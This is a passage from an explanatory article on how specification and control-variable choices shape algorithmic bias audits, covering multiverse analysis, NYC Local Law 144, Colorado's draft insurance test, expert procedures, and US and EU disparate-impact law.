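Suppose the eight specifications without ratings give significant gaps of $3,500 to $4,500, and the four with ratings give gaps of $500 to $1,500 that are not significant. An auditor who reported only one of the 12 could honestly find either discrimination or none. A reader who sees all 12 can tell that the sample, the bonuses and the form of experience hardly matter, and that the finding depends on whether the ratings are fair.

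Analysts often show such results as a specification curve, which plots the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. They can also measure how much a decision matters by comparing how often the finding holds under each option. Here the finding holds in all eight specifications without ratings and in none of the four with them.

### Ten published papers retested

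Gao and Xiao used AI agents to carry out a multiverse analysis of ten published studies from a management journal, whose identities they withheld. The agents first reproduced each paper's main estimate, then ran 1,755 alternative specifications in total. The median cost was $56 per paper. These are four of the results:

| Paper | Specifications with the published direction | Also significant | What mattered most |
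|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The control variables |
| C | 95% | 3% | How the authors calculated standard errors |
| E | 22% | 0% | Who was in the comparison group |
| J | 93% | 47% | A check for effects before the treatment |

The direction of a result was usually more stable than its statistical significance. The published papers mostly did not discuss the choices that mattered most. In five of the ten, the data contradicted a statement about the analysis, such as that a particular choice made no difference.

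Paper A studied the effect of a new policy, but several of its control variables were questionable because they recorded things that happened after the policy began. Two of them changed when the policy did, so they may have been mediators. Without the controls, the typical estimate was about half the published one, in the same direction.

Paper J shows that a finding can hold across many specifications and still be wrong. The published effect was significant in 91 of its 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment, which suggests that the groups already differed. Running more specifications doesn't help if they all share the same flaw, such as a missing variable.

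The researchers drew only five of the ten papers at random from the journal's articles. They chose two because of their topics and picked the other three while still building the system, so the figures don't show how often published findings are fragile. None of the ten papers was a bias audit.

### Choosing a favourable fairness score

Jan Simson, Florian Pfisterer and Christoph Kern applied multiverse analysis to fairness in machine learning. Zhang and Chu (2026) write in *Same Model, Different People* that this work shows one model can get very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices, so someone could "hack" a fairness metric by picking the score they like.

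Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60% of 600 white applicants, 57% of 300 Asian applicants and 42% of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. A vendor could instead compare white applicants with everyone else. The tool recommends 213 of the other 400 applicants, or 53%, so the ratio becomes 0.89 and the tool passes. The model and its decisions haven't changed, and the vendor can truthfully say that the groups are larger and the figures more precise. A reader who sees only the 0.89 can't tell that another grouping gave 0.70.

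The same vendor could also try different cut-off scores, time periods and rules for missing data. Each choice might be defensible, so a reviewer who checked only the reported specification might find nothing wrong. The reviewer would need to know what else the vendor had tried.

Zhang and Chu held the models, records, cut-offs and audit code fixed and varied only how computers carried out the arithmetic. Small differences in numerical precision changed some individual decisions but none of the verdicts in the tests they had planned in advance.

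Larger alterations sometimes changed the result. One language model failed an audit by sex at full precision but passed when the researchers ran it in a compressed format. The model had to predict from census records whether people had jobs. The gap between men and women in how often it predicted "employed" fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which was within the audit's five-point limit.

However, the compressed model also gave that answer for 54% of people instead of 45%. When the researchers made it select as many people as the original had, it failed again on that measure. Every verdict that changed in the main tests was also too close to the limit to call, given the uncertainty in the data. No verdict changed under the four-fifths rule.

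### Fair cities that fail an audit

The choice of baseline can also produce false findings even when no one is trying to select a result. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated cities of 800 people in which they knew whether the decisions were fair. The protected group lived mostly in certain areas. In the fair cities, outcomes depended on merit and on local conditions, such as the labour market, that were unrelated to where the protected group lived.

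The simulated audit compares people of similar merit who live in different areas. It measures how often the person in the area with more protected-group members gets the worse outcome, giving more weight to pairs whose areas differ more. Some of these cases would occur by chance even in a fair city. To estimate how many, the auditor uses a model of fair decisions to generate 499 new sets of outcomes for the same residents. The auditor flags the city if at most 24 of these sets show at least as much disparity as the real outcomes. If the model is right, this should flag about 5% of fair cities.

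The result depends heavily on the model of fairness:

| What may affect outcomes in a fair city | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Merit only | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Merit and broad regional patterns | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| Merit and fine local patterns | 0.6% | 11.0% |
| The true causes | 5.3% | 73.4% |

With the merit-only baseline, the auditor declares 15.9% of fair cities unfair, about three times as many as with the true baseline. This is a form of omitted-variable bias. Local conditions are unrelated to the protected group on average, but in any one city they may happen to be worse where the group lives, and the auditor then mistakes their effect for discrimination.

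This mistake is more common in larger audits. In a separate set of simulations, the merit-only baseline flagged 11.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 21.4% of those with 1,600. More data make it easier to detect that the merit-only model is wrong, but the auditor takes the model's error as evidence of unfairness.

Adjusting for fine local patterns in outcomes causes the opposite problem. If the patterns are detailed enough, they also capture where the protected group lives, so the adjustment hides real discrimination. Controlling for postcode can do the same in a lending audit.

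A real auditor doesn't know the true causes and can't work out from the outcomes which local patterns are legitimate. Jafta and colleagues therefore want the regulator to decide this before anyone looks at the outcomes, since a later choice could be tuned to produce a desired verdict. Even then, an audit that finds no bias may be weak evidence of fairness. When the auditor also had to estimate merit and the make-up of each area from the data, as in practice, the recommended method caught only 22.4% of unfair cities.

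### Screening specifications before seeing the results

Critics object that a multiverse mixes good specifications with bad ones. If managers' ratings are biased, the four pay specifications that include them are wrong, and running them alongside eight others doesn't make them more credible. Counting how many specifications show a gap makes this worse, because anyone can change the count by adding specifications. A company could add two more versions of the rating, such as a three-year average and a score grouped into bands. That would add eight specifications that show no significant gap and lower the share that show one from 67% to 40%, without any change in the company's pay.

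The usual reply is that someone must screen every specification before seeing its result. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the options and another checks whether each is theoretically justified, statistically valid and different enough from the rest. The second agent also chooses the significance test in advance. Across the ten papers, it rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The system excluded the invalid options and flagged any questionable ones it used.

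Screening specifications in advance prevents people from rejecting them because they dislike the results, but they may still disagree about which ones are valid. When a model from another company repeated the whole process, its ratings matched the original system's on 66% of the options both had considered, and it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, the original system found that 10% of specifications supported the published conclusion, while the other model found 46%. The other model had never proposed controlling for trends that existed before the treatment.

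Researchers also choose which decisions are important enough to vary. Linde and colleagues point out that this choice gives researchers another way to influence the result, and they recommend registering the list of decisions in advance. For a bias audit, that would mean recording the options and the reasons for them before anyone calculates a gap.

Even this would leave some disputes unresolved. Arcidiacono and Card would have disagreed about whether Harvard's personal rating was a valid control even before either of them ran a regression. In the pay audit, a careful screener could remove the duplicate versions of the rating but might have no evidence on whether managers were biased. The auditor should then report the results with the rating and the results without it separately.

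## How a contested audit could be settled

A pay auditor can report one gap that controls for managers' ratings and another that doesn't. This describes the dispute accurately, but someone still has to decide whether the company discriminated. Lawmakers, courts and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to decide, which differ mainly in who chooses the control variables.

| Procedure | Who chooses the controls | Record of use |
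|---|---|---|
| A rule that allows no controls | The lawmaker | New York City, since July 2023 |
| A rule that lists permitted controls | The regulator | Colorado drafted one in 2023 but has not adopted it |
| A neutral expert or monitor | Someone the court or the parties appoint | Rare, and one lending monitorship ended in deadlock |
| Advance registration | The auditor, before seeing the outcomes | Standard for drug trials, unusual for bias audits |
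| A joint list of disputed variables | Each side, for its own estimate | The rival reports in the Harvard case came close |
| A search for a less discriminatory model | Nobody at first, because the argument is about performance | In the US employment statute since 1991 |

### New York City's rule of no controls

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The law requires no adjustment for qualifications and sets no minimum ratio.

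Under this rule nobody can shrink a gap by adding a control, but the even-handed tool in the two-job example would get an impact ratio of 0.54. A defender of the law could reply that a low ratio carries no penalty and only shows where to look. That reply works only if readers treat the ratio as a starting point. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found one auditor who announced that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown.

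A team that includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union spent more than a year searching for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios, and an audit that covers many groups is more likely to include at least one low ratio. Reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each. If 4% of ratios are low and they vary independently, about 70% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

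Fixing the controls left employers and vendors much freedom over the sample. An auditor may pool data from several employers and kinds of job, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, an auditor may use "test data", which in one case were scores from a random-number generator. The team couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits.

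Missing data could also change many of the results. To see how much, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that every applicant of unknown race belonged to one group. If *s* of that group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants have no recorded race, then

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and half of all white applicants, so the ratio of the two selection rates is 1. Another 60 applicants have no recorded race. If all 60 are Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 31% to 69%, depending on how many of the 60 were selected, and the ratio could be as low as 0.63. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they spread the missing applicants across groups in proportion to the known ones,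 the figure fell to 28%.

The median rule for scores can hide a gap even when the data are complete. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them are from group A and 70 from group B, the ratio of interview rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is 0.54.

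The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Most of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found little wrong, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations. The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to search for violations without a complaint or to investigate all 17.

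Employers also decide for themselves whether their software counts as a covered tool, so the shortage of audits doesn't prove that they are breaking the law. But it does mean that three years of Local Law 144 have provided little evidence about how well unadjusted ratios work when employers use them properly. The law also takes its racial categories from a workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing that report (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*), so the city may have to write its own categories.

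### Colorado's list of permitted controls

Colorado tried to fix the specification in more detail. Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) bars insurers from using outside data, such as credit histories, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a test for life insurers, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. It has four steps:

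1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race from first name, surname and address.
2. It runs a logit regression of approval on estimated race. It may control for the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If a group's approval rate differs from that of white applicants by a statistically significant amount, and by at least five percentage points, the insurer must test individual variables.
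4. It runs two regressions on all its variables, one with estimated race and one without. If the coefficient of any outside variable differs between them, the insurer must treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

A similar test applies to premiums, with a threshold of 5%.

A public list of controls lets people argue about each one before they know whose results it will change. In its comments on the draft, the American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional body, asked how the regulator had chosen the five controls and why health history was not among them. The draft doesn't explain the choice. Suppose a serious illness lowers the chance of approval by 20 percentage points and is 20 points more common in one group. Controlling for it would then reduce that group's approval gap by four points, enough to bring a six-point gap below the threshold. The regulator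 could answer that unequal access to care may have caused some of the illness, but a life insurer would still have a strong reason to consider the illness.

The list also lets insurers choose the most favourable of 32 combinations of controls, because it states that they "may" use the five, not that they must. They would have to report which combination they used. Requiring all five would remove the choice.

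The academy also warned about relying on statistical significance. If a small insurer approves 90% of 1,000 white applicants and 80% of 30 Black applicants, the draft's logit regression gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the limit of 0.05. So the insurer would not have to investigate its ten-point gap further, while a large insurer with a five-point gap would.

The fourth step has the most serious problem. The academy pointed out that adding a variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients, so harmless variables could fail the test. The step can also clear the variable that caused the gap. Suppose an insurer charges $10 per $1,000 of cover to people with good credit and $12 to people with poor credit, and that 60% of Black customers and 20% of white customers have poor credit. Black customers pay $11.20 on average and white customers $10.40. If a fifth of customers are Black,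 their average premium is 6% above the overall average, which triggers the fourth step. But credit alone determines every premium, so its coefficient is $2 whether or not race is in the regression, and credit would pass the test.

Colorado has not adopted any version of the test, so it has no agreed way to measure discrimination by insurers. Insurers asked what to write about testing in their annual reports when no rule defined it, and the regulator waived that reporting requirement in 2024. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the regulator reissued the waiver on June 10, 2026, and extended it to car and health insurers. Insurers must still follow the state's rules on governing their models, which require them to manage the risk of discrimination. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) describes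 the extension of those rules to car and health insurance.

### Neutral experts and monitors

A court can ask a neutral expert to choose the control variables for a single case. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a US judge appoint such an expert, whom both sides may question. Judges seldom do this. In a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one federal judge in five had ever appointed one.

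A neutral expert has no reason to favour either side, but must still choose a specification. In the football experiment, none of the 29 teams had a stake in the result, and the most skilled teams disagreed about as much as the rest. A court that appointed one of those teams would have received one of many possible answers, and the appointment would have made that answer seem authoritative. Judges can reduce this problem by giving the expert a narrower task. In the Harvard case, for instance, a neutral expert could have arranged blind scoring of a sample of essays, without deciding whether the personal rating belonged in the model.

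English courts can order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. Australian judges often question the experts together, so that each can respond to the other. In an audit dispute, either procedure would quickly show which disagreements are about calculations and which are about judgement. But each side still pays its own expert, and the more confident speaker may do better in a live session. If the experts have to write the joint statement first, the judge can compare what they say in the session with what they wrote.

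Researchers who disagree sometimes run an adversarial collaboration, a study they design together. Daniel Kahneman had found that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023 they published a joint reanalysis of Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third author. They found that happiness levelled off among the least happy people, roughly a fifth of the sample, and kept rising with income for the others. The method worked because both men cared more about finding the answer than about winning. A company facing a large judgment may care more about winning, but it could still agree in advance on what evidence would change its position.

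The best-known neutral review of a lending algorithm ended in disagreement over a different question. In 2020, Upstart, a company whose software assesses borrowers for banks, agreed with two advocacy groups to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The monitor looked for versions of the model that would reduce racial disparities and found one it considered promising, but Upstart objected that it was less accurate. They still disagreed about how to judge whether a small loss of accuracy mattered when the final report came out in March 2024. The monitor had access to the model and both sides had cooperated, but nobody had the authority to decide. A court-appointed monitor, like the one who oversees the New York police after *Floyd*, can take a disagreement back to the judge.

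### Registering the specification in advance

An auditor can also commit to a specification before seeing any outcomes. Medical researchers have long had to register their main outcome before a trial. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Treatments and trial methods also changed, so registration may not explain the whole fall, but its size suggests that researchers had been choosing favourable outcomes.

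Bias audits are harder to register because employers already have their old hiring records and may have analysed them privately. An auditor could instead register an analysis plan for the next six months of applications, or have a third party withhold the hiring decisions until both sides have agreed on the plan.

Registration stops people from choosing controls to get a result, but it doesn't make the controls appropriate. A company could register a pay regression that includes biased ratings and then follow the plan perfectly. Two opposing experts could also register different plans and still disagree. Registering a multiverse analysis has the same limit.

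### A joint list of disputed variables

The parties could instead write down each variable they disagree about, the reasons on both sides and the estimate with and without it. Take a hypothetical employer whose screening tool recommends 50% of 1,000 applicants from group A and 30% of 1,000 from group B. The employer wants to control for three variables:

| Disputed variable | Points it takes off the gap | Applicants' objection | Evidence that could help |
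|---|---|---|---|
| Job applied for | 6 | Recruiters steered group B | Recruiters' messages and records of who saw the job ads |
| Years of experience | 4 | The work takes only three years to learn | Output of employees with more and less experience |
| Interviewers' "culture fit" score | 7 | Interviewers marked group B down | Blind rescoring of the same interviews |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the three variables are unrelated to one another within each group, so controlling for each one reduces the gap by the same number of points whatever else is in the model. The gap is 20 points with no controls and three points with all of them, and its standard error is about two points. The applicants can therefore report a very large gap, and the employer can report that no significant gap remains.

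Working through the list is more useful to both sides than defending those two figures. Suppose the recruiters' messages show no steering. The applicants then accept the job as a control, and the gap is 14 points. Suppose also that the output records show that experience helps only for the first three years. Both sides agree to count only those years, which reduces the gap by two points instead of four, to 12.

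Only the culture-fit score is still in dispute. The gap is 12 points without controlling for it and five points when it is controlled for, and both figures are more than twice the standard error. The tool therefore recommended fewer people from group B than the agreed factors can explain, whoever is right about the interviewers. The remaining disagreement is over whether group B lost about 120 recommendations or about 50.

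The parties could also narrow this range by having people who can't tell which group an applicant belongs to rescore a sample of interview transcripts. Suppose the average difference between the groups falls from 1 point to 0.4. If both sides accept the weight that the tool gives the score, 40% of the seven points attributed to the score, or 2.8 points, would be legitimate, and the gap would be about nine points.

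The employer might say that some unrecorded skill explains the rest. A sensitivity analysis shows that this skill would have to explain five points, nearly as much as the choice of job does, to remove even the smallest of the three estimates. The employer would need evidence for such a claim under the *Bazemore* line of cases.

Real variables usually overlap, so how much each one reduces the gap depends on which others are already in the model, as happened with the gap in personal ratings at Harvard. The list then has to show an estimate for every combination of disputed variables, which is manageable for three variables (eight estimates) but not for ten (1,024). A judge could limit the list to variables that change the estimate by more than an agreed amount.

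A party could also delay the case by disputing everything. Requiring a reason and a proposed test for each entry would discourage that, though it would favour the side with more money for experts. A more basic problem is that the employer has the messages, the output records and the interviews. The applicants in *Mobley* couldn't even get the hiring records. A joint list therefore needs a rule for missing evidence, such as dropping a control if the employer refuses to release the records that could show whether that control is tainted. This rule could be unfair to an employer who never kept the records, but it would also give employers a reason to keep them.

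Evidence can't settle some disagreements. If group B has less experience because other employers discriminated, the parties may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether this employer should be allowed to count experience. The list can't resolve that, but with it a judge could rule on the question directly instead of choosing between two experts' models.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

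The employer and the applicants could avoid much of the argument about culture fit by testing a version of the tool that leaves it out. Suppose this version picks equally good employees and has a gap of 13 points instead of 20. The employer could then switch to it without anyone having to decide whether the interviewers were biased. Both versions assess the same applicants, so differences between the groups can't explain why one version has a smaller gap.

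This idea is already the last step of a disparate-impact case in US employment law. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* why that step is difficult with AI. A complainant would seemingly have to build a competing model, which takes computing power, expertise and training data. Developers often refuse to share the data or the model, claiming they are trade secrets.

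The researchers propose showing that a better model exists without building it. For any size of gap between groups, a model of a given size has a lowest achievable error. A graph of these values is called a Pareto frontier. If the employer's model has a higher error than the frontier shows at the same gap or a smaller one, it could be improved. The complainant trains as few as seven small models, fits a formula to their results and uses it to predict the frontier for a model as large as the employer's.

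The formula gives an upper limit on the lowest possible error. A model with an error above this limit could therefore be improved, but one with an error below it might be improvable too. Cen and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data, where it held up even when some of its assumptions were false. The method requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. That is much less than a full copy of the model, but more than the *Mobley* applicants have been able to get from Workday's customers.

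The method also has to measure discrimination and performance, and either measure can raise the dispute over controls again. It measures discrimination by the raw difference in selection rates. In the two-job example, searching for a smaller raw gap would push the employer to change a tool that treats everyone within each job alike. If the employer measures performance by managers' ratings, and managers share the interviewers' biases, the version without the culture-fit score will look less accurate and the biased score will seem necessary.

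Even with a good measure, the parties must decide how much less accurate an alternative model may be. Upstart and its monitor did not get past this question. A lender could treat any loss of accuracy as a cost, since even a small increase in defaults is expensive across many loans. The borrowers could reply that a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates may not be real. The gap between groups is also uncertain, so a developer who tries hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest gap will have picked partly on luck, and should check that model on new applicants.

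Choosing between models by their racial effects also raises a legal objection, because it takes race into account. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion test because of the racial pattern in the results. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it fairly for everyone. Comparing models before using any of them fits that exception better than replacing one after applicants have received their results. The Justice Department's recent opposition to disparate-impact rules makes this distinction riskier to rely on.

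### Where these disputes can now be heard

These procedures need a regulator or court willing to hear the case, and in the US most federal agencies have stopped hearing disparate-impact cases. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*). The health department did the same in 2026 (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

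What this means for a complainant depends on the statute:

- **Federally funded programmes.** The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private people can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Once an agency stops enforcing its own rule, they have almost nowhere to take a federal claim of this kind about, say, a hospital's risk score.
- **Jobs.** Applicants can still sue under Title VII and, as in *Mobley*, under the law on age discrimination. The EEOC projected that its withdrawal from the Uniform Guidelines would take effect in January 2027. This would not change how other agencies apply them, the National Law Review notes, although the federal personnel office has already removed them from its own hiring rules.
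- **Credit.** It is unclear whether courts will accept the reading of the statute behind the CFPB's new rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Mortgage applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 to cover disparate impact.

The retreat also settles some disputes over controls in advance, because any neutral factor that the decision-maker really used is a legitimate control in a disparate-treatment case. Experts can still argue about whether a variable itself reflects bias, as they did over Harvard's personal rating, but no longer about whether it is relevant to the job.

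States have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions, including the use of tools that have a discriminatory effect (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). In Connecticut, employers have been unable since October 2026 to defend themselves by saying that software made the decision. The state's civil rights commission may consider whether an employer tested for bias, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). Testing doesn't guarantee protection, so the commission will have to judge the quality of the test, including its choice of controls. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict lending rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

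European Union law still treats disparate impact as discrimination, under the name "indirect discrimination". Once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must show that its practice serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), a Danish company paid women less on average than men, under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The EU's highest court ruled that an employer in this position must prove that its system is fair. An employer with an opaque pay system therefore can't win simply because its workers lack the data to choose the right controls. But the same court decided in 2012 that a rejected job applicant has no automatic right to see the successful candidate's file, though a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer.

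The EU's AI Act classes hiring and credit-scoring software as high-risk and requires developers to check their data for bias, but it doesn't prescribe a statistical test. The EU's 2023 pay transparency directive comes closer to a jointly agreed list of controls. An employer must carry out a pay assessment with workers' representatives if the average pay of women and men in the same category of work differs by at least 5%, and the employer neither justifies the gap by objective, gender-neutral criteria nor corrects it within six months. Member states had until June 2026 to write this into national law, so there is little evidence yet of how employers and workers will handle a control they disagree about.
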